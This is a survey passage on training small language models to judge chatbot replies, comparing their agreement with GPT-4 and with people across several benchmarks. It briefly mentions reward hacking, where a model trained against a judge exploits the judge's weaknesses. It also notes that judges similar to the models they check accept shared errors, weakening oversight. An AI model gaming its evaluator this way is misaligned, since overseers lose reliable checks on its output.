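Phi-3-mini clearly improved. The other two models improved by only 5 or 6 points when engagement is excluded, which could be due to chance in a sample of 139 replies.

Training brought the models only slightly closer to GPT-4's subjective opinions. Mendonça and colleagues infer a shift towards those opinions because the gains were larger with engagement included. But after training, 28% of Phi-3-mini's comments on flawed replies, about 39 comments, were valid if engagement was ignored but invalid if it was counted. GPT-4 had found an engagement issue in only 47 replies, so the trained model still missed at least four-fifths of these issues. About two-thirds of its improvement came from naming other faults, such as contradictions, which people are more likely to regard as faults too.

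Training also brought the wording of the models' comments closer to GPT-4's, as measured by BLEU-4. The score rose from 21.6 to 36.1 for Phi-3-mini and from 9.8 to 40.4 for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B's comments were then closer to GPT-4's wording than Phi-3-mini's were, but they named the faults correctly less often. Even Flan-T5-xl, the worst judge of the six, reached 27.4 after training, higher than any untrained model.

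Word overlap is misleading here because GPT-4's comments follow a few patterns, and a model can learn these without finding the fault in a reply. For example, "The response contradicts what she said about her pay" and "The response fits what she said about her pay" differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

### Scores from people

The trained models' correlations with human ratings changed much less than their correlations with GPT-4:

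| Judge | FED, ρ | FED, r | DSTC10, ρ | DSTC10, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.449 → 0.491 | 0.528 → 0.514 | 0.331 → 0.355 | 0.351 → 0.363 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.319 → 0.376 | 0.370 → 0.387 | 0.208 → 0.273 | 0.224 → 0.291 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.504 → 0.450 | 0.544 → 0.460 | 0.308 → 0.348 | 0.328 → 0.360 |
| GPT-4, untrained | 0.586 | 0.641 | 0.406 | 0.415 |

On average, training raised the three small models' Spearman correlation with GPT-4 by 0.26, but raised their correlation with people by only 0.02 on FED and 0.04 on DSTC10. FED is small enough that a change of 0.05 in either direction could easily be due to chance. DSTC10 is larger, and all three models improved on it.

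Phi-3-mini's Spearman correlation on FED rose, but its Pearson correlation fell. One possible cause is that GPT-4's scores tend to jump from 5 straight to 2. A model that copies this pattern could rank replies slightly better and still fit FED's average human ratings less well, because those averages change gradually.

The models may have learned GPT-4's habits instead of learning to judge. The best evidence for this is Llama-3-8B, which after training agreed much more with GPT-4 on SODA-Eval but less with people on FED. The training data also contain GPT-4's false alarms.

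However, GPT-4's agreement with people limits what small models can gain by imitating it. A perfect copy of GPT-4 would reach only 0.406 on DSTC10. Phi-3-mini's gains on FED and DSTC10 were small, at 0.02 and 0.04, but each closed about a third of the gap between its untrained score and GPT-4's. The old replies in these benchmarks also seldom test the skills that SODA-Eval teaches, so they are a poor measure of improvement.

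I suspect that the models learned some of each, and that Phi-3-mini learned the most about judging, since its explanations also improved. Comparing the models with human ratings of newer replies would be a better test. Five annotators scored 100 replies from the SODA-Eval test set, but the paper doesn't compare the small models with them. If Phi-3-mini resembled people only through what it shares with GPT-4, its correlation with the annotators' first ratings would be about 0.594 × 0.73, or 0.43. A much lower correlation would mean that it had mostly copied the parts of GPT-4's scoring that people don't share. With 100 replies, the margin of error would be about ±0.16, so only a large difference would be informative.

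### Training without a teacher's scores

A judge can also learn from examples whose labels are known from how they were made. Zhang and colleagues built the 200,000 such training examples in *xDial-Eval* from conversations between people. They labelled a real reply in its own context as relevant and a mismatched one as irrelevant, and labelled intact dialogues as coherent and disturbed ones as incoherent. No model supplied any scores. The researchers used LoRA here too.

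On single replies in English, Alpaca-7B's correlation with people rose by 0.21, a far larger gain on human ratings than any of the SODA-Eval models made. For whole dialogues, the benefit depended on the model's earlier training:

| Model, English dialogues | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.036 | 0.444 |
| Phoenix-7B | 0.312 | 0.339 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.441 | 0.420 |

After being trained to judge, LLaMA-2-7B, which had no instruction tuning, only matched Alpaca without that training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned models already had the knowledge needed to judge coherence. Training Alpaca on English examples alone lowered its average for dialogues across the ten languages from 0.336 to 0.291.

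The old chatbots in the test data often wrote irrelevant replies, and the invented examples contain the same kind of reply. The large gains on single replies therefore don't show that human conversations are better training material than GPT-4's scores. A judge trained this way would have little to detect in replies from newer chatbots.

In *ECoh*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) tried to make harder examples by having GPT-3.5 read a dialogue and write one coherent and one incoherent reply, each with a short explanation. In one dialogue, a customer wants to swap a dress for a smaller size. The incoherent reply is "Oh, that's great to hear! I hope it fits perfectly." It is polite and about the dress but ignores the request.

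The dataset has more than 130,000 replies in five languages. Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters learned to write an explanation and then judge whether a reply was coherent. GPT-4 wrote the test replies, and language experts accepted more than 97% of a sample.

After training on several languages, even the 0.5-billion-parameter judge reached an F1 score of 0.945, compared with 0.600 for the same model without training and 0.910 for GPT-3.5. The small judge can beat GPT-3.5 because it learns from incoherent replies that GPT-3.5 wrote on request, not from GPT-3.5's judgments, and writing an incoherent reply is easier than spotting one.

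On FED, however, the ECoh models judged relevance less well than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The best of them, the 1.8-billion-parameter version trained on English, had a correlation of 0.294 with people's ratings, compared with 0.269 for the untrained version, 0.403 for GPT-3.5 and 0.511 for GPT-4. (The text calls these Spearman correlations and the table's caption calls them Pearson.) The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the judges could answer only yes or no, and FED has few replies that are relevant but incoherent.

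In one of the errors, the judge labelled a joke a contradiction. A person in a chat says he is refactoring code and, when asked what that means, replies that it's a good question and he doesn't even know what he is doing. People rated the joke 1.6 out of 2 for relevance. Mendonça and colleagues found that ECoh sometimes rejected human replies for being unhelpful, and that GPT-3.5 and Qwen made similar errors. The researchers suggest adding coherent human replies to the training data.

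### General judges trained on GPT-4's output

Most trained judges assess answers to instructions, not chat. For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected 105,000 questions, each with a pair of answers drawn from 11 models, and had GPT-4 score both answers and give reasons. They used 100,000 of the questions to train Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. JudgeLM writes the scores before the reasons, so a developer who needs only scores can stop it early. The 7-billion-parameter version can judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight graphics cards.

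Zhu and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in some training examples, along with GPT-4's scores, so that the model would judge the answers by their text instead of their position. They also found that judges trained without reference answers did badly when given one, and that judges trained with reference answers did badly without one. Training on a mix of both kinds of example reduced this problem.

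One paper reports that its trained judges agree with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time, and compares this with a maximum of 82% agreement between people in an earlier study. But the 82% came from different questions and different judges. The models were also trained on GPT-4's verdicts, which makes agreeing with it easier than agreeing with a judge whose verdicts they had never seen.

*Prometheus* (2023) trained a judge to follow custom scoring guides instead of one fixed idea of quality. Its successor allows a direct comparison between a judge's gains with its teacher and its gains with people. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, trained one copy of a model to score single answers and another to choose between two, then combined them. The simplest version of this is a weighted average of the two sets of parameters,

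θ = α·θ₁ + (1 − α)·θ₂

though a variant of it worked best. The scoring data had 100,000 examples, with 20,000 for each score from 1 to 5, so Prometheus 2 didn't face SODA-Eval's surplus of 5s.

The table compares the Pearson correlations of the 7-billion-parameter version with those of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size and family. Only the last test used questions and scoring guides made the same way as those in the training data.

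| Standard | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Prometheus 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, FLASK test | 0.377 | 0.545 | 0.168 |
| Claude 3 Opus, FLASK test | 0.437 | 0.561 | 0.124 |
| GPT-4, FLASK test | 0.448 | 0.617 | 0.169 |
| GPT-4, Feedback Bench | 0.586 | 0.882 | 0.296 |

On FLASK, agreement with people rose by as much as agreement with GPT-4. This is the best evidence here that training on GPT-4's output can teach a small model something people would recognise as judgment. If Prometheus 2 had only picked up GPT-4's quirks, its agreement with people and with Claude should have risen less than its agreement with GPT-4. But Prometheus 2 had a reference answer and a scoring guide for each question, and a judge of chat has no reference answer. A developer who relied on the figure of 0.882 would also greatly overestimate the model's accuracy on new material.

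Training a judge on GPT-4's scores may not be necessary. In *Self-Judge*, Ye and Ng (2024) had a chat model rate its own answers, with an answer from GPT-4 as a reference. They averaged each rating with a measure of how similar the two answers were in meaning, and used the results to train a 13-billion-parameter judge that works without references. Its average Pearson correlation with GPT-4 was 0.587 on 850 general instructions. Auto-J, a judge of the same size that they describe as distilled from GPT-4's scores, reached 0.435.

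The comparison favored the new judge, which had trained on instructions from the same collection as the test instructions and on answers from the models it was scoring. GPT-4 also supplied the reference answers and 150 scores for tuning the average. Even so, a small model apparently learns a good deal from seeing good answers, which are easier to check than scores.

### Failures outside the training task

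Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that a fine-tuned judge is not a general substitute for GPT-4. They tested four such judges on each other's test sets and on MT-Bench, where the answers span several turns. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score a single answer, and Auto-J to do both.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Prometheus test (r) | MT-Bench |
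|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.398 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.417 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.614 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.864 | 53.2% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.742 | 66.9% |

On its own test, Prometheus beat GPT-4, but it managed only 24.6% when it had to choose between answers. Having it score each answer separately and then comparing the scores raised its result to 54.2%, which is still poor. JudgeLM, by contrast, did almost as well on PandaLM's test as PandaLM itself. Much of the drop in performance therefore came from changing the format of the task, and less from changing the questions.

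Other results are harder to attribute to format. Huang and colleagues tested judges on four sets of answer pairs designed to mislead, in which the worse answer was more fluent or more detailed. The fine-tuned judges picked the better answer 17% to 47% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 did so 64% to 77% of the time. This weakness is worrying in a judge of chatbot replies because newer chatbots usually contradict themselves in fluent sentences.

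The judges had also stopped responding to instructions. Auto-J was right 63.1% of the time when asked specifically about made-up facts in dialogues, and 64.5% of the time with its usual general prompt. GPT-4 reached 84.5%. Adding worked examples to JudgeLM's prompt lowered its accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task. To support this, they trained three quite different judges on the same Prometheus data. Two were versions of Vicuna-7B, one that wrote its verdict and one that output a number directly, and the third was DeBERTa, a network about 20 times smaller. The three judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.95 to 0.98, but with GPT-4's at only 0.62 to 0.63.

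SODA-Eval's six models, too, learned from identical data, yet their correlations with GPT-4 ranged from 0.28 to 0.59, which suggests that the data alone didn't decide the outcome. A model probably needs the ability to find a contradiction several lines back before this training begins, whereas DeBERTa could apparently learn what it needed for the Prometheus test during training. The performance of the models trained on SODA-Eval also didn't drop sharply on FED or DSTC10, but both tests still involve scoring a single reply. Nobody has reported how well these models compare two replies or score a whole conversation.

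Training on more than one format partly solves the problem. Prometheus 2 is trained both to score answers and to choose between them. On the MT-Bench pairs where people had a preference, its 7-billion-parameter version agreed with that preference 70.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Kim and colleagues didn't test misleadingly fluent answers in the same way, so this result doesn't answer that objection.

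Huang and colleagues propose sending the cases a small judge is least confident about to GPT-4. They estimate confidence from how evenly the judge spreads its probability over possible next tokens, after subtracting the same measure for the model it was fine-tuned from. When the least confident half of cases went to GPT-4, JudgeLM's average over four tests rose from 69.7 to 77.5, compared with 78.9 for GPT-4 alone. This halves the GPT-4 bill, but it doesn't suit anyone who chose a small judge to keep text off other companies' servers.

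In 2025 and 2026, researchers also trained judges by reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and earns a reward when the verdict matches the label. It can reason in its own words, so training no longer consists mostly of copying a teacher's phrasing. The reward can also depend on how far the model's score is from the label, which the loss used for SODA-Eval ignores. But the method still needs labels, and if they came from GPT-4, the model would earn a reward for repeating GPT-4's false alarms.

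## 2025 and 2026: small judges are checked against people and newer models

After training, Phi-3-mini agreed with GPT-4 at 0.59 on SODA-Eval, and GPT-4 agreed with people at 0.73. The formula for three judges allows Phi-3-mini's correlation with people to be anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.98.

### Why two correlations don't fix the third

This is because each judge's scores, minus their average, can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per reply, and the correlation between two judges is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Phi-3-mini's arrow lies about 54° from GPT-4's, and the arrow for people lies about 43° from GPT-4's. Phi-3-mini and people are therefore 11° apart and correlate at 0.98 if their arrows lie in the same direction from GPT-4's, but are 97° apart and correlate at −0.12 if they lie in opposite directions from it.

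Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, gives the formula that covers the cases in between:

cos c = cos a · cos b + sin a · sin b · cos γ

where a and b are the two known angles, c is the unknown one, and γ is the angle between the two directions of departure. The first term is the product of the known correlations, here 0.43. The second depends on cos γ, which statisticians call the partial correlation. It measures whether the small model and people depart from GPT-4 on the same replies and in the same direction. If Phi-3-mini's departures are plain noise, cos γ is zero and its correlation with people is 0.43.

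The LessWrong essay *when is correlation transitive* calculates that two equal correlations guarantee a positive third only if they exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71. It adds that correlation carries over on average if the variables are in some sense "generic". A small model trained on GPT-4's scores is hardly a generic case, because it is trained to match GPT-4 even where people disagree with GPT-4. Given GPT-4's correlation of 0.73 with people, a small model would need a correlation of 0.68 with GPT-4 to guarantee any positive correlation with people, and 0.96 to guarantee one of 0.5.

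The 0.59 and the 0.73 also come from different samples of replies, so even the range from −0.12 to 0.98 is only a guide. Finding out how well the small model agrees with people requires having people score the same replies.

### A competition for judges under 13 billion parameters

In 2025, the twelfth Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC12) compared small judges directly with people. According to *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, the organisers allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters because research on judges often relied on prompting GPT-4 or Claude. Entrants had to score whole conversations on ten qualities: empathy, trust, skill, talent, capability, relevance, non-repetition, proactivity, curiosity and overall quality.

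The 120 test conversations date from late 2024. Six students talked to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Llama-3-70B, about subjects such as finding an apartment or handing in homework late. The students filled in a survey after each conversation, and their answers served as the standard. Entrants could practise on 185 earlier conversations.

Neither of the two teams beat the organisers' baseline, a single prompt that asked Llama-3-8B for all ten scores. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came second, which prompted models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The same team also trained ModernBERT, which has 395 million parameters, on human ratings. Their paper identifies the baseline as Llama-3.1-8B.

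The official score was the average Spearman correlation over the ten qualities, ignoring minus signs. The second column below puts the signs back:

| System | Average, signs ignored | Average, signs kept | Overall quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, Llama-3-8B | 0.168 | 0.122 | 0.377 |
| Prompted 7B and 8B models | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.310 |
| ModernBERT, trained on ratings | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
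| Other team, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.136 | 0.090 | 0.312 |

The organisers ignored the signs of the correlations because some entrants might have reversed the scale for a quality. But Elizabeth and colleagues tuned their systems for positive correlations, so their negative results are errors. On skill, for example, their prompted models had a correlation of −0.22, so they tended to give higher scores to conversations in which the students saw less skill. If the signs had counted, the other team would have finished ahead of them, and the small trained network would have been level with the baseline.

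The official scores are also close to what random scoring would produce. They average the absolute values of correlations, so positive and negative chance results don't cancel, and a judge that scored 120 conversations at random would still average about 0.07. There is stronger evidence for overall quality, where the baseline's correlation of 0.377 has a 95% interval from about 0.21 to 0.52. An 8-billion-parameter model with no extra training therefore tracks people's opinion of a modern chatbot to some extent.

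Some of the disagreement comes from the students' ratings, because each conversation had only one rater. If two students would have agreed about as well as two SODA-Eval annotators did, at 0.44, even a judge that perfectly predicted the average student's rating would reach only √0.44, or 0.66. Six students provided all the test ratings, so a generous student and a harsh one could also produce large differences that no judge could predict from the text.

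The students and the judges were also asked slightly different questions. Students were asked whether the chatbot had *genuine* empathy, while the baseline was prompted to rate whether it demonstrated understanding and compassion. A student who thinks no program has genuine empathy would give a low score to a very kind reply. The baseline's correlation for empathy was 0.06. Its prompt also defined skill and talent in nearly identical words, and its correlations for the two were −0.10 and 0.10.

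All of the judges favoured Mistral's chatbot, which the students ranked much lower. The survey doesn't explain this mistake, but the organisers think it is probably why correlations fell so far between the practice data and the test.

Elizabeth and colleagues found that ModernBERT's correlations fell sharply between their practice data and the test. Relevance fell from 0.79 to −0.10, non-repetition from 0.75 to 0.14, proactivity from 0.79 to 0.08 and curiosity from 0.68 to 0.09. The researchers suspect overfitting and point out that the scales had changed. In the practice data, scores for these four qualities ranged from 0 to 100, yet most lay between 6 and 10. It looks as if the file combines two surveys with different scales. If so, the network could have done very well by recognising which survey a conversation came from, without judging anything.

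The prompted models' average correlation fell less, from 0.22 to 0.15. The team had tried five prompt styles, three models and several ways of shortening the conversation, and kept the best combination for each quality. How they shortened the conversation affected the results slightly more than which model they used. However, they chose the combinations using half of the practice data, and that half had only about 60 rated conversations for most qualities. With so few, a correlation varies by about 0.13 by chance, so some of the winning combinations were probably just lucky.

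The limit of 13 billion parameters also applied to a second task, recognising unsafe replies. The best entry scored 0.96 at separating safe from unsafe replies in several languages, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When safety depended on the customs or laws of a particular country, the best score was 0.51. Small models could evidently answer a fairly clear-cut question about dialogue, but not one that required local knowledge.

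### Faults that large judges miss

A low correlation in DSTC12 could mean that the judges were too small or that the task is too hard for any current judge. *MEDAL*, which appeared in 2025 and was revised in 2026, provides some evidence on the second possibility because its judges include GPT-5, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. Its smallest judge with a published size, Qwen3-Next, has 80 billion parameters, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well small models judge.

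The researchers built the benchmark in three steps:

1. One language model played a human user and talked to one of eight open chatbots in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese or Spanish. The user model received a scene, a personality and a mood, while the chatbot saw only the conversation. A third model checked that the user's lines sounded natural.
2. GPT-4.1 removed conversations in which the user model had slipped out of its role, which left 35,927. It then marked eight kinds of fault in the chatbots' replies.
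3. The researchers picked 100 conversations per language, balancing the kinds of fault, the overall scores and the chatbots. Ten annotators with training in linguistics then judged these 600 conversations themselves, usually two per language.

The judges received the annotators' guidelines as their prompt. All of them recognised faultless conversations about as well as people did. They were much worse at finding faults, which the paper measures with F1. If people find that 50 conversations lack empathy, and a judge also flags 50 but is right about only 20, its F1 is 0.4. Even the best judges scored below 0.4 for missing empathy and for lapses of common sense.

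These faults rarely show in the wording. For example, a list of practical advice is an unsympathetic reply to news of a bereavement, even if nothing in it is false, repetitive or off topic. The judges came much closer to people on factual errors, repetition and unintelligible text. Models that reason at length before answering did better than comparable models that don't, mostly because they missed fewer faults, although this was less true of OpenAI's models.

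Small models are unlikely to do well where these judges failed. The SODA-Eval results fit this, since even the trained Phi-3-mini missed most cases in which a reply lacked an emotion or behaviour that the situation called for. Testing small judges directly would still be useful, and such a test could use the same 600 conversations with human labels.

The benchmark probably makes judges look too good at finding faults. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to select the conversations that people then labeled, so faults that GPT-4.1 can't detect are rare in the benchmark. They acknowledge this bias but defend GPT-4.1 as a screener because it found more of the faults than any other judge. This defense is partly circular, as most of the faulty conversations were included because GPT-4.1 had flagged them.

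The simulated users make the judge's task harder in one respect, because a language model playing a user is polite and seldom complains about a bad reply. When a real user writes "I just told you that", the judge has a strong sign that the previous reply was bad.

### Open judges in 2026

The highest agreement between open judges and people on conversation in 2026 comes from a study of speech. *MultiTalk* (2026) has a speech system play a named participant in a recorded meeting, dinner or other conversation, and a judge then scores the transcript. The researchers compared two judges, Google's Gemma-4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, with people on 100 samples, 20 from each of five speech systems. The table gives Spearman correlations, and its last column is the product of the first and third:

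| Scores | Gemma and people | Qwen and people | Gemma and Qwen | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General quality | 0.845 | 0.761 | 0.838 | 0.708 |
| Multi-party skills | 0.854 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.656 |
| Meeting role | 0.888 | 0.734 | 0.720 | 0.639 |
| Final score | 0.898 | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.761 |

Neither model is small, but at two bytes per parameter they take up 62 and 54 gigabytes, so each fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics card.

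These correlations are far higher than those in DSTC12, probably in part because the judges were better, but also because the five speech systems differed so much in quality that they were easy to rank. The systems' average scores ranged from 2.5 to 13, on a scale where the human participants averaged 69. In the Chinese conversations, two systems could hardly speak the language and scored below 0.5, while two others scored about 16.

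The table is also unusual in reporting all three correlations, between Qwen and Gemma, Gemma and people, and Qwen and people. Someone who had only the first two might multiply them to estimate the third. For the final score, this gives 0.761, but the measured correlation was 0.846, and the estimate was too low in every row. This would be expected if Gemma's scores contain some noise of their own, which lowers both of Gemma's correlations but doesn't affect how well Qwen matches people.

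Phi-3-mini's correlation with people on SODA-Eval could be higher than 0.43, because GPT-4's scores contain noise too. It could also be lower, because Phi-3-mini was trained on GPT-4's scores and may have picked up scoring patterns that people don't share, whereas Qwen presumably never trained on Gemma's scores.

For models under 13 billion parameters, the evidence from 2026 is thinner and comes mostly from other tasks. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 small judges on machine-written summaries that experts had rated:

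| Judge | r with experts | ρ with experts | κ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.380 | 0.293 | 0.240 | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.101 | 0.078 | 0.034 | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.016 | −0.013 | −0.002 | 47% |

Models from the Phi-4 and Qwen3 families did best. Among the Llama 3 models, agreement with the experts depended heavily on size, and the smallest model had no measurable agreement. The 3-billion-parameter model was right two-thirds of the time, but its kappa was close to zero, which shows again why raw agreement misleads. *SLMJury* also covers conversations, using questions from MT-Bench, but there it compares the small judges only with a larger model, so their agreement with people on conversations is as uncertain as Phi-3-mini's.

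*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B as a cheap judge for rewarding a model when it writes human-like replies. Over 100 samples, Qwen's scores had a correlation of more than 0.5 with Claude Opus 4.5's on two qualities, similarity of meaning and completeness of information. Over 50 samples, Claude's scores had a correlation of more than 0.5 with people's on the same two qualities. These results don't establish how well Qwen agrees with people. If both correlations were exactly 0.5, Qwen's correlation with people could be anything from −0.5 to 1.

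Claude did worse on the other two qualities. Even after much work on the prompt, its correlation with people's judgments was 0.34 for the intention behind a reply and 0.35 for the reply's style. The paper also gives examples of reward hacking, in which a model trained to score well with a judge learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A judge used as a reward therefore needs to be more reliable than one that only ranks finished chatbots.

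A little human data can compensate for a weak judge, at least when the aim is to rank models. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *SLMEval*, had a compressed version of Llama 3.1, which runs on a laptop, score pairs of motivational messages from a to-do list app. They then gave each competing model i a weight pᵢ, based on a sample of people's preferences, and counted model i as the winner over model j if

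pᵢ · Sᵢⱼ > pⱼ · Sⱼᵢ

where Sᵢⱼ is the judge's score for model i's message in that pair. The resulting rankings correlated with people's at 0.48 for daily pep talks and 0.57 for recommendations. G-Eval with GPT-4 reached 0.41 on the first task and −0.55 on the second.

The comparison makes the small judge look better than it is, because the weights already reflect people's opinions about which models are better. With strong enough weights, even random scores would produce a decent ranking. On a public set of answer pairs, the method predicted people's choices 58.8% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the best GPT-4 method. Still, a developer who can collect a few hundred human comparisons may gain more from using them this way than from using a larger judge.

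How much agreement a judge ought to reach depends on how well people agree, and on conversations they often don't. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, had five annotators and OpenAI's o4-mini assess meetings and debates. On overall consistency, one annotator's scores correlated with the others' at 0.52, and o4-mini's correlated with people's at 0.55. For particular faults, the results varied widely:

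| Fault | Agreement among people (ρ) | o4-mini and people (ρ) | Turns flagged by people, on average | Turns flagged by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.21 | 0.04 | 6 | 4 |
| Repetition | 0.37 | 0.61 | 18 | 23 |
| Unclear intent | 0.21 | 0.67 | 10 | 42 |

Contradictions were so rare, at about six in 1,080 turns, that neither of their correlations means much. In the last row, the correlation is high, at 0.67, even though o4-mini flagged four times as many turns as people did. The correlation compares the number of flags in each conversation, so flagging too many turns doesn't lower it if the excess is even across conversations.

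### Judges and their relatives

In 2023, researchers suspected that judges favour text from related models but lacked the data to prove it. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers need an independent standard of quality before they can call the preference a bias.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) examines a less obvious form of the problem, in which a judge scores a chatbot trained on text that the judge or a related model wrote. The chatbot's replies then resemble the judge's own phrasing and organisation. In the paper's tests, each judge was clearly biased towards chatbots trained on its text. The bias was larger for smaller chatbots and hardest to detect on subjective questions. Both conditions are common in open-ended chat, where developers often train small chatbots on a larger model's text and most of the qualities being judged are matters of opinion.

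Two models can also give similar answers even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses thousands of exam questions to measure how similar judges are to the models they evaluate. One of its judges, Gemma-2-9B, is small enough to have met the size limit for DSTC12. Similarity is a problem for oversight because a judge that shares a chatbot's error will accept it as correct, and adding a second judge helps little if it shares the error too.

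A small judge trained on GPT-4's scores could inherit GPT-4's bias toward particular chatbots, and the usual tests would barely reveal it. Suppose a judge's scores are perfect except that it adds half a standard deviation to the scores of one chatbot in six. Its scores would still have a correlation of 0.98 with the true ones, but the favoured chatbot might rise several places in a ranking. SODA-Eval can't reveal this kind of bias at all, because GPT-3.5 wrote every reply in it and any bonus would apply to all of them equally.

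DSTC12 included several chatbots, so the organisers were able to notice that the judges favoured Mistral's. The judges came from the Llama, Qwen and BERT families, so they weren't favouring a model from their own family. They may all have rewarded some feature of Mistral's style that the students disliked. A developer who uses a judge to choose between chatbots should compare its ranking of the chatbots with people's, as well as checking how well its scores for single replies correlate with theirs.

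### Repeating the studies without GPT-4

Many of the comparisons in this field can no longer be repeated in full, because OpenAI has withdrawn or is about to withdraw the models that served as teachers and judges. OpenAI lists the following shutdown dates for its ordinary service, the last two of which come from its November 2026 list:

| Model | What researchers used it for | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
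| gpt-4-1106-preview | Scores in SODA-Eval | March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | Scoring AI therapists for empathy | October 23, 2026 |
| o4-mini | Finding faults in meetings and debates | October 23, 2026 |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Judges in MEDAL | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | Screening in MEDAL | January 14, 2027 |

The first GPT-4 version, gpt-4-0314, also closed in March 2026. All the GPT-4 versions a researcher could plausibly have used in 2023 have now closed, so it hardly matters which one scored the data for the comparison of 28 open models.

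In April 2026, OpenAI announced a second shutdown date, in October, for the SODA-Eval teacher. A user who replied to the *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's forum pointed out that the model had already been shut down in March. The October date seems to apply to versions that customers had fine-tuned.

Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, but it planned to retire GPT-4 Turbo on November 11, 2025, according to its *model retirements* page. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown by making a deal with its sales team. It also warns that it may retire models with "preview" in their names with as little as two weeks' notice, though it gave six months' notice for the SODA-Eval teacher.

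Researchers with the stored scores can still train Phi-3-mini again, try a newer small model on the same 12,237 test replies, or give the small models GPT-4's full prompt. But they can no longer query gpt-4-1106-preview, which produced those scores. This means they can't measure how closely it reproduces its own scores on SODA-Eval, or run it with the SODA-Eval prompt on the 100 whole dialogues from July 2024 to explain the gap between 0.38 and 0.73.

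Extending the benchmark to replies from newer chatbots now requires a new teacher, whose scores won't be interchangeable with GPT-4's. A 4 from one may correspond to a 3 from the other. Having the new teacher also score some of the old replies would address this. At GPT-4's old price, scoring the whole test set would cost about $115. If the teachers disagree, only human ratings can show which is more accurate.
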